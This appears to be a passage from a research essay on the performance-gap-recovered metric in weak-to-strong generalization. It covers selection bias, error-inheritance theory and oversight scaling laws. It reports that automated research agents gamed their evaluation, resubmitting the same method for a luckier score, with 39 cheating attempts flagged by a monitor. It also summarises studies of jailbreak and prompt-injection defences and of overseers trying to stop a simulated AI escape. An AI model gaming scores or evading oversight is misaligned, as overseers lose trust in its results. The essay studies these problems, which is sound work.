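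The 0.97 therefore supports the conclusion that, on this preference task, a training procedure using weak labels brought Qwen3-4B-Base almost level with the same model trained on correct labels, after a long search guided by the correct test answers. The student never trained on those answers, but they determined which student the researchers reported. The score doesn't estimate how well the method would do on another pair, or what the agents could have found without a server to score their attempts.

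### Later evidence and criticism

No independent team appears to have published a replication of the 0.97, although the code and data are public. The closest later evidence comes from the August 2026 follow-up, in which agents tried to reduce alignment failures. In the full paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues warn that their main comparison with human researchers uses the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and that the maximum of many noisy scores is biased upwards.

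They also tested what happens when agents optimize for a single test. One team worked only on a test of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. On two other prompt injection tests, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and did worse than the untrained model on the other (−11.9%). Three larger teams worked on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. All three improved on their own test, but on average their winning methods made almost no difference on tests the teams had not seen.

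A high rank on one test can also be a poor guide to results on another. Chen and colleagues took methods from different places in two of their rankings and audited the resulting models separately, using another AI to invent scenarios meant to provoke bad behaviour. Lower audit scores indicate safer behaviour.

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
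| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On deception, the top method did no better than one from the middle of the ranking. On prompt injection, the middle method achieved a 6.2-point improvement, compared with 6.6 for the top method. Selecting on noisy scores could produce this pattern, but so could a limit on how safe such small models can become. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell which explanation is right.

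A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. One of these repeated submissions reached the top three of its ranking.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute raise a broader objection. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites the April experiment as an example of agents optimizing for an alignment metric. It argues that people still have to judge whether a higher score reflects a real improvement and whether it will carry over to other settings, and that they often judge badly. Optimizing research for human approval also tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. A fresh test set can expose a lucky score, but it can't reveal a flaw that every available test shares.

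### Designing a search that selection can't flatter

Most of the bias is avoidable if researchers separate the search from the final measurement. A sound experiment could go as follows:

1. Train the supervisors and ceiling models before the search begins, with several seeds each, and don't replace them afterwards.
2. Try equally many settings for the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model. Choose the student's checkpoint with weak labels and the ceiling model's with correct ones. If the student combines several models, the ceiling should too.
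3. Score the agents' attempts on a development set. Keep a final dataset that returns no scores to anyone during the search.
4. Write down the chosen method and all its settings, train it again with new seeds, and score every run once on the final dataset. Report the average, along with W, S, C and the number of versions scored during the search.
5. Repeat the fourth step on model pairs that played no part in the search, with new supervisors and ceiling models for each.

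The final dataset should include new tasks as well as new questions. In the April experiment, some methods exploited accidental patterns in the mathematics and code data and still scored well on the harder problems meant to test generalization. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend searching on several datasets and then testing on entirely new ones. Chen and colleagues came close to this in August. They chose among the leading methods using a benchmark that the agents never saw, then measured the chosen method with an audit they had not used in the selection.

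The agents in this design still learn from correct answers during the search, because those answers are used to score the development set. That is acceptable if the aim is to develop a method on tasks people can mark and then use it on tasks they can't. The final dataset imitates the tasks people can't mark, so researchers should use its correct answers only to calculate the scores. If they adjust the method after seeing those scores, they need another final dataset.

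New model pairs should differ in the features that a method depends on. For the method that failed on code, a useful test would include a strong model with poor zero-shot performance. Testing a method that trains one student would take less than 30 hours, compared with the 800 hours that the agents spent looking for it. This is our calculation, based on five seeds each for the supervisor, student and ceiling model at under two hours per training run.

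## Whether the score removes differences in capability

Dividing the gain by the gap between two models corrects for the size of that gap only if the gain grows in proportion to it. Otherwise, a PGR of 0.50 on each of two model pairs doesn't show that a technique worked equally well on both.

### The proportional-gain condition

If a technique recovers the same share k of every gap, then

S − W = k(C − W),

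and its PGR is k on every pair. If the gain follows any other rule, the same technique gets different PGRs on different pairs. For example, a technique that adds 4 points to any supervisor's score has a PGR of 0.50 when the gap is 8 points and 0.25 when it is 16. The technique did the same thing both times, and the division produced the decline.

A gain can also have a fixed part, a, and a proportional part, k(C − W). Dividing by the gap then gives

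PGR = k + a / (C − W).

As the gap widens, PGR falls towards k if a is positive and rises towards k if a is negative. The value of a might be negative because training always reduces the student's ability somewhat. The table shows four invented techniques that have the same PGR when the gap is 8 points (our calculations).

| What the technique does | Gain, 8-point gap | PGR | Gain, 16-point gap | PGR |
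|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 4 points | 4 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Adds 2 points and a quarter of the gap | 4 | 0.50 | 6 | 0.375 |
| Recovers half the gap | 4 | 0.50 | 8 | 0.50 |
| Recovers three quarters of the gap but costs 2 points | 4 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.625 |

The condition also depends on the scale, because a gain that is proportional to the gap in accuracy usually isn't proportional in log-odds.

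### Two students with one supervisor

Burns and colleagues had AlexNet supervise two newer vision models, and their results show how PGR and the raw gain can disagree. We calculated the gains and gaps in this table.

| Student | Supervisor's score | Student's score | Ceiling | Gain | Gap | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 | 7.1 | 0.578 |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 | 18.3 | 0.415 |

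The ViT-B/8 student gained nearly twice as many points but has the lower PGR. If every student gained 4.1 points from AlexNet's labels, the ViT-B/8 student would have scored 60.7%, for a PGR of 0.22. If the gain were proportional to the performance gap, it would have scored 67.2%. Its actual score is about halfway between these two figures (our calculations).

The ViT-B/8 student is 3.5 points more accurate than the ResNet-50 student, so it would be the better choice for someone who needs a model to use. But it left 10.7 points of its ability unused, compared with 3.0 for the ResNet-50 student, and that difference would matter more to someone studying how much ability weak labels fail to bring out.

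With 10,000 test images, the difference in accuracy is about five standard errors (our calculation), but the difference in PGR could be due to chance. Burns and colleagues also trained the ResNet-50 student for 20 passes through the data and the ViT-B/8 student for only five, so the students differed in more than their capability.

### How PGR changes with model size

If gains were proportional to gaps, PGR would stay the same as the models changed in size. Burns and colleagues tested this with supervisors and students from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Ordinary training on weak labels produced a different pattern in each of their three main settings.

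- **Language tasks:** PGR rose with the size of the student. It was above 0.2 even when the supervisor was very weak and the student had many orders of magnitude more compute.
- **Chess puzzles:** PGR fell as the student grew. It could exceed 0.4 when the two models were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors.
- **Reward modelling:** PGR stayed around 0.1 and almost never passed 0.2, even when the two models were fairly close in size.

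In reward modelling, the gain is closest to being proportional to the gap. The chess results look more like a fixed gain, since the students' accuracy levelled off while their ceilings kept rising. On the language tasks, the gain grew faster than the gap. No single rule fits all three, so we can't apply a PGR measured on one pair to a larger pair unless we know which pattern the task follows.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports that, in chatbot training, a model with 7 billion parameters improved more when its supervisor was the same size than when the supervisor had 1.5 billion. If the improvement were proportional to the gap between supervisor and student, the smaller supervisor should have produced the larger improvement. This evidence is only suggestive, because a difference in parameters is not the same as a difference in scores.

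On chess, PGR was high when the student was only slightly larger than the supervisor, so Burns and colleagues replaced one large step in size with three smaller ones. The supervisor labelled data for a slightly larger model, that model labelled data for the next, and so on up to the largest student. They call this bootstrapping, though it is unrelated to the statistical method of that name. With bootstrapping, chess accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off. In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

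The reward modelling result is a further sign that PGR doesn't describe a technique alone. Suppose every step recovered 0.1 of its gap, with a supervisor at 60% and ceilings of 65%, 70% and 75% for the three students. Training the largest student directly would take it to 61.5%. Training the three students in turn would take it to 62.8%, nearly doubling its PGR to 0.19 (our calculations). A preliminary experiment could have missed a difference of 1.3 points. But a weakly trained student may also be a worse supervisor than its accuracy suggests, because the next student will keep the same kind of errors.

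### The confidence loss

A technique can also help some pairs of supervisor and student but hurt others. The confidence loss achieved its best-known result, a median PGR of nearly 0.80, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. A single PGR averaged over all pairs would show neither result.

The method changes the answer that the student learns to predict. In place of the weak label, the student trains towards

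(1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own prediction, rounded to yes or no.

Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counted as yes, which matches their balanced datasets. The weight α started at zero and rose over the first fifth of training, so the student learned something about the task from its supervisor before it began to train on its own predictions.

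This probably explains why the method suits large students. When a large student confidently disagrees with a small supervisor, the student is usually right, and reinforcing its answer prevents it from learning the supervisor's mistake. A small student's confidence is less justified.

But Burns and colleagues also used a maximum α of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The largest students therefore received a stronger treatment, which may explain some of the difference between pairs. Running both values of α on every pair would show how much.

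### Which errors the student inherits

In the theory of weak-to-strong training, a student copies some of its supervisor's errors and discards others, and which ones it copies depends on both models. This may explain why pairs of models with the same gap can have different PGRs.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied tasks where the answer is a number and the error is the average squared distance from the true value. They measured the disagreement between student and supervisor in the same way, as the average squared distance between their predictions, and called it the misfit. Under certain assumptions, they proved that

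student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

In other words, the student gains at least as much as it disagrees.

The proof treats each model's predictions as a point in space. The predictions that the student can learn form a region, and training on weak labels takes the student to the point in that region closest to its supervisor. If the region contains the truth and is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, then the lines from the student to the supervisor and from the student to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the squared distance from the student to the supervisor (the misfit) plus the squared distance from the student to the truth (the student's error).

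Charikar and colleagues found that the gain almost exactly matched the misfit in experiments on synthetic data and on predicting molecular properties such as solubility. When they had the better model supervise the worse one in the synthetic experiments, the misfit matched the student's loss instead. Disagreement is therefore a good sign only if the student is better equipped for the task than its supervisor.

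Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact result for a simple kind of linear student. Such a student copies the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and discards the rest. Its error is the ceiling model's error plus the inherited part, so from the definition of PGR we get

PGR = 1 − (inherited error) / gap.

Two pairs with equal gaps have equal PGRs only if their students inherit equal amounts of error. For the gain to be proportional to the gap on every pair, the inherited error must also be proportional to the gap, and the theory does not imply that it is.

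In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors' average error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The situations differ only in whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest errors. If the ceiling model's error were 2 in both situations, PGR would be 0.67 in the first and −0.33 in the second (our calculations).

They also show that the models' predictions are not always enough to tell these situations apart. In another example, the supervisor's and student's predictions stay the same, but there are two possible sets of correct answers. With one set, the student's error is 1 higher than the supervisor's, and with the other it is 3 lower. The PGRs are −0.44 and 0.29 (our calculations), and no amount of unlabelled data would show which PGR is right.

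### Equal gaps with unequal scores

Dong and colleagues varied the overlap between the features that the supervisor and the student use while keeping nearly everything else constant. To explain why overlap matters, they imagine two models that identify a car's make. If the supervisor uses the shape of the body and the student uses the logo, the supervisor's mistakes are like random noise for the student, which can average them out. If both models use the shape, the student learns the mistakes.

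In their synthetic task, the supervisor used 200 features and the student 100, with an overlap equivalent to 90, 50 or 10 features. When both models can represent the task well and there are plenty of weak labels, their theory gives a minimum PGR of

1 − overlap / number of supervisor features.

For the three overlaps, this is 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 (our calculations). The measured PGRs also rose as the overlap shrank. The gap was about the same each time because the supervisor's and ceiling model's errors barely depended on the overlap. In the age estimation experiment, one student learned from five different supervisors, and PGR again tended to be higher when the overlap was a smaller share of the supervisor's features.

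*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) gives an example where the overlap changes together with the gap. The ceiling model makes almost no errors, and a supervisor with error e produces a student with error e², so a supervisor error of 0.4 leads to a student error of 0.16. The gap is then e, the gain is e − e², and PGR is 1 − e. Even though the student and the training method stay the same, PGR falls steadily as the supervisor gets worse, while the raw gain is largest at e = 0.5 and smaller on either side (our calculations).

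In language models, too, PGR depends on the kind of error. Burns and colleagues took correct labels and flipped just enough of them to match a weak model's accuracy. In different versions, they flipped the labels of random questions, the longest questions, the shortest, those the ceiling model was least sure about, or those it got right with the most confidence. PGR varied widely, even though label accuracy and the ceiling were the same in every version.

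Another experiment made copying as easy as possible by adding the weak label to each question, phrased as somebody's opinion. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The weak labels had not changed, but the student could now reproduce all of the supervisor's errors by reading the labels in the questions. One worry is that future models will copy human errors more readily than today's students copy a small model's, and this experiment is an extreme version of that situation.

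### Disagreement in yes-or-no tasks

The link between disagreement and gain is looser when researchers measure accuracy. On a yes-or-no question, a student that disagrees with its supervisor either corrects a mistake or makes a new one. The gain is the share of questions corrected minus the share spoiled, which means that

gain = disagreement − 2 × share spoiled.

If a student disagrees with its supervisor on 20% of questions, correcting a wrong answer on 15% and replacing a right answer with a wrong one on 5%, its accuracy is 10 points higher than the supervisor's. If the 20% is instead split evenly between the two, the student gains nothing (our calculations).

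Later work extends the theory to classification, but measures error by cross-entropy, which penalizes a model for giving the right answer a low probability. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, proved a similar result for cross-entropy. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed the requirement that the student's possible predictions form a convex region. A student can improve in cross-entropy without answering more questions correctly, so neither result guarantees a higher PGR measured in accuracy.

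Burns and colleagues found that on the language tasks, larger students agreed less with their supervisors, especially where the supervisors were wrong, and PGR rose. On chess, larger students also agreed less, but their accuracy levelled off and PGR fell. A chess position has many legal moves, so a student can disagree with its supervisor and still be wrong.

### False trends from shared terms

A plot of PGR against the gap can show a trend where none exists. Both quantities are calculated from W and C, so an error in measuring either score shifts a point along both axes.

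Selecting pairs by their measured gaps causes bias here too. When the errors in the two scores are about the same size, they push PGR towards 0.5 in pairs whose gaps are overestimated and away from 0.5 in pairs whose gaps are underestimated. This makes PGR rise with the measured gap if the true PGR is below 0.5 and fall if it is above.

Suppose a researcher tests many pairs that all have a true gap of 6 points and the same true PGR. The measured gaps will still vary. The table shows the average PGR among pairs whose measured gaps are 4 or 8 points, assuming independent errors of equal size in W and C (our calculations).

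| True PGR | Average PGR at a measured gap of 4 | Average PGR at a measured gap of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

Measured gaps of 4 and 8 points would both be common with 1,000 questions per test. The researcher might conclude that a poor technique gets better and a good one gets worse as the capability gap between the models widens, even though neither technique's performance changes from pair to pair.

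These false trends shrink as the tests get larger. They are unlikely to explain the chess results, where the students' accuracy visibly levelled off, but they could easily produce a mild slope among a few pairs with small gaps.

### Better tests

Researchers who want to find out how a technique depends on capability should train every student on labels from every supervisor, as Burns and colleagues did for many model sizes. If a study uses each model only once, the better supervisors may always be paired with the better students, which would make it impossible to separate their effects.

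Here is an invented example with two supervisors and two students (our calculations).

| Supervisor | Student with a ceiling of 80% | Student with a ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Scores 70%, PGR 0.50 | Scores 72%, PGR 0.40 |
| 70% | Scores 76%, PGR 0.60 | Scores 82%, PGR 0.60 |

The results with the weaker supervisor suggest that PGR falls as the student improves, but with the better supervisor it seems not to depend on the student. The gap alone doesn't determine PGR here, since the weaker supervisor with the weaker student and the better supervisor with the better student both have gaps of 20 points but PGRs of 0.50 and 0.60.

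The simplest check is to plot the gain against the gap for all the pairs. If the gain is proportional to the gap, the points lie close to a straight line through zero, whose slope is the PGR. A line that meets the vertical axis above zero suggests a fixed gain, and a curve means no single PGR describes the technique.

This plot avoids the division, but the floor, W, still appears on both axes. If the measured W is 1 point too low for every pair, a line that should pass through zero with a slope of 0.5 will seem to start half a point above zero (our calculation), which looks like a fixed gain. Random errors in the gap flatten the line, which also looks like a fixed gain. Researchers can reduce these problems by testing the supervisor and ceiling model on many more questions than they need for the student.

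They can also avoid the shared term altogether. Rearranging the definition of PGR gives

S = k × C + (1 − k) × W,

so under proportional gain the student's score is a weighted average of the ceiling and the floor. Researchers can fit S to C and W by ordinary regression, with a constant and without forcing the two weights to add up to 1. If the constant is clearly different from zero, or the weights clearly don't add up to 1, the gain isn't proportional. If the weight on C is near zero, stronger students are getting nothing extra from the same supervisor. The regression works only if C and W vary separately, which is another reason to combine every supervisor with every student.

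The results from such an experiment are not independent, because pairs share supervisors and ceiling models. One lucky ceiling run affects a whole column of the table. To calculate an interval, researchers should resample entire supervisors and students, not individual pairs. With only two or three of each, the interval will rightly be wide.

The score also depends on the number of weak labels. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that students outperformed smaller teachers only when the amount of teacher-labelled text was limited. With enough of it, the student's error rose again until it matched the teacher's. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds a similar pattern in theory, with the best results at an intermediate number of labels. If one student trains on ten times as many weak labels as another, a difference in PGR may only mean that it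 has come closer to imitating its teacher. Even with equal numbers, a larger student may start to imitate sooner, so repeating the experiment with several amounts of data is worthwhile.

Researchers should first compare techniques within each pair, where PGR and accuracy give the same ranking. They can then look at how the difference in accuracy between the two techniques changes with W and C. This would show directly where the confidence loss starts to help, without having to summarize all the pairs in one number.

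### Oversight scaling laws

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) instead keep capability as a variable in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to defeat an opponent. The overseer has to identify a hidden killer among the players in Mafia, judge a debate, find malicious behaviour in a computer program, or stop a simulated AI from escaping. Engels and colleagues ran many combinations of overseer and opponent in each game and rated every model separately in each role.

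They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has a rating of G and the opponent H, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer has a 50% chance of winning when its rating equals its opponent's, and a 9% chance when its rating is 400 points lower. Engels and colleagues modelled how these ratings depend on general ability, which they took from a public leaderboard where people vote for the better chatbot answer. In their model, a system's rating is flat until the system is capable enough to play the game, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again when more ability no longer helps.

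The slope of that line differs between games and between roles. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters did hardly any better. With malicious code, the attackers' ratings rose steeply with general ability and the overseers' hardly rose at all. If both sides gain 100 points of general ability, the gap between them stays the same, but by our reading of the model the judge's chances improve in debate and the overseer's get worse with malicious code. The gap in general ability is enough to predict the result only if both slopes are equal, a condition much like proportional gain.

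Engels and colleagues also estimated how well oversight would work in stages, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. For a final system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% with malicious code and 9.4% in the escape game. The chances were lower for stronger systems.

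These figures can't replace PGR. A win rate has no ceiling based on the strong model's ability, so it doesn't show how much of that ability the overseer used. The leaderboard also measures both what people like and what models can do. But weak-to-strong researchers could borrow the format and report the student's score as a function of the supervisor's and the ceiling model's scores, so readers can see how it changes as either one improves.

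### What the division is good for

Raw gains have their own bias, because even a perfect technique can add only a few points when the gap is narrow. PGR avoids this bias and lets readers compare tasks as different as solving chess puzzles and predicting human preferences. It also shows how much of the gap remains on any one pair, whether or not gains on other pairs would be proportional to the gap.

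Burns and colleagues cared most about how much of the strong model's ability remained unused. They concluded from the low PGR on reward modelling, among other results, that ordinary training on human feedback will probably work poorly for superhuman models without new methods. The students did beat their supervisors, so the raw gains alone could have looked encouraging. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a theoretical paper, makes the same distinction. It counts weak-to-strong training as a success whenever the student has a lower error than its teacher, and uses PGR to measure how close the student came to the result it could have reached with correct labels.
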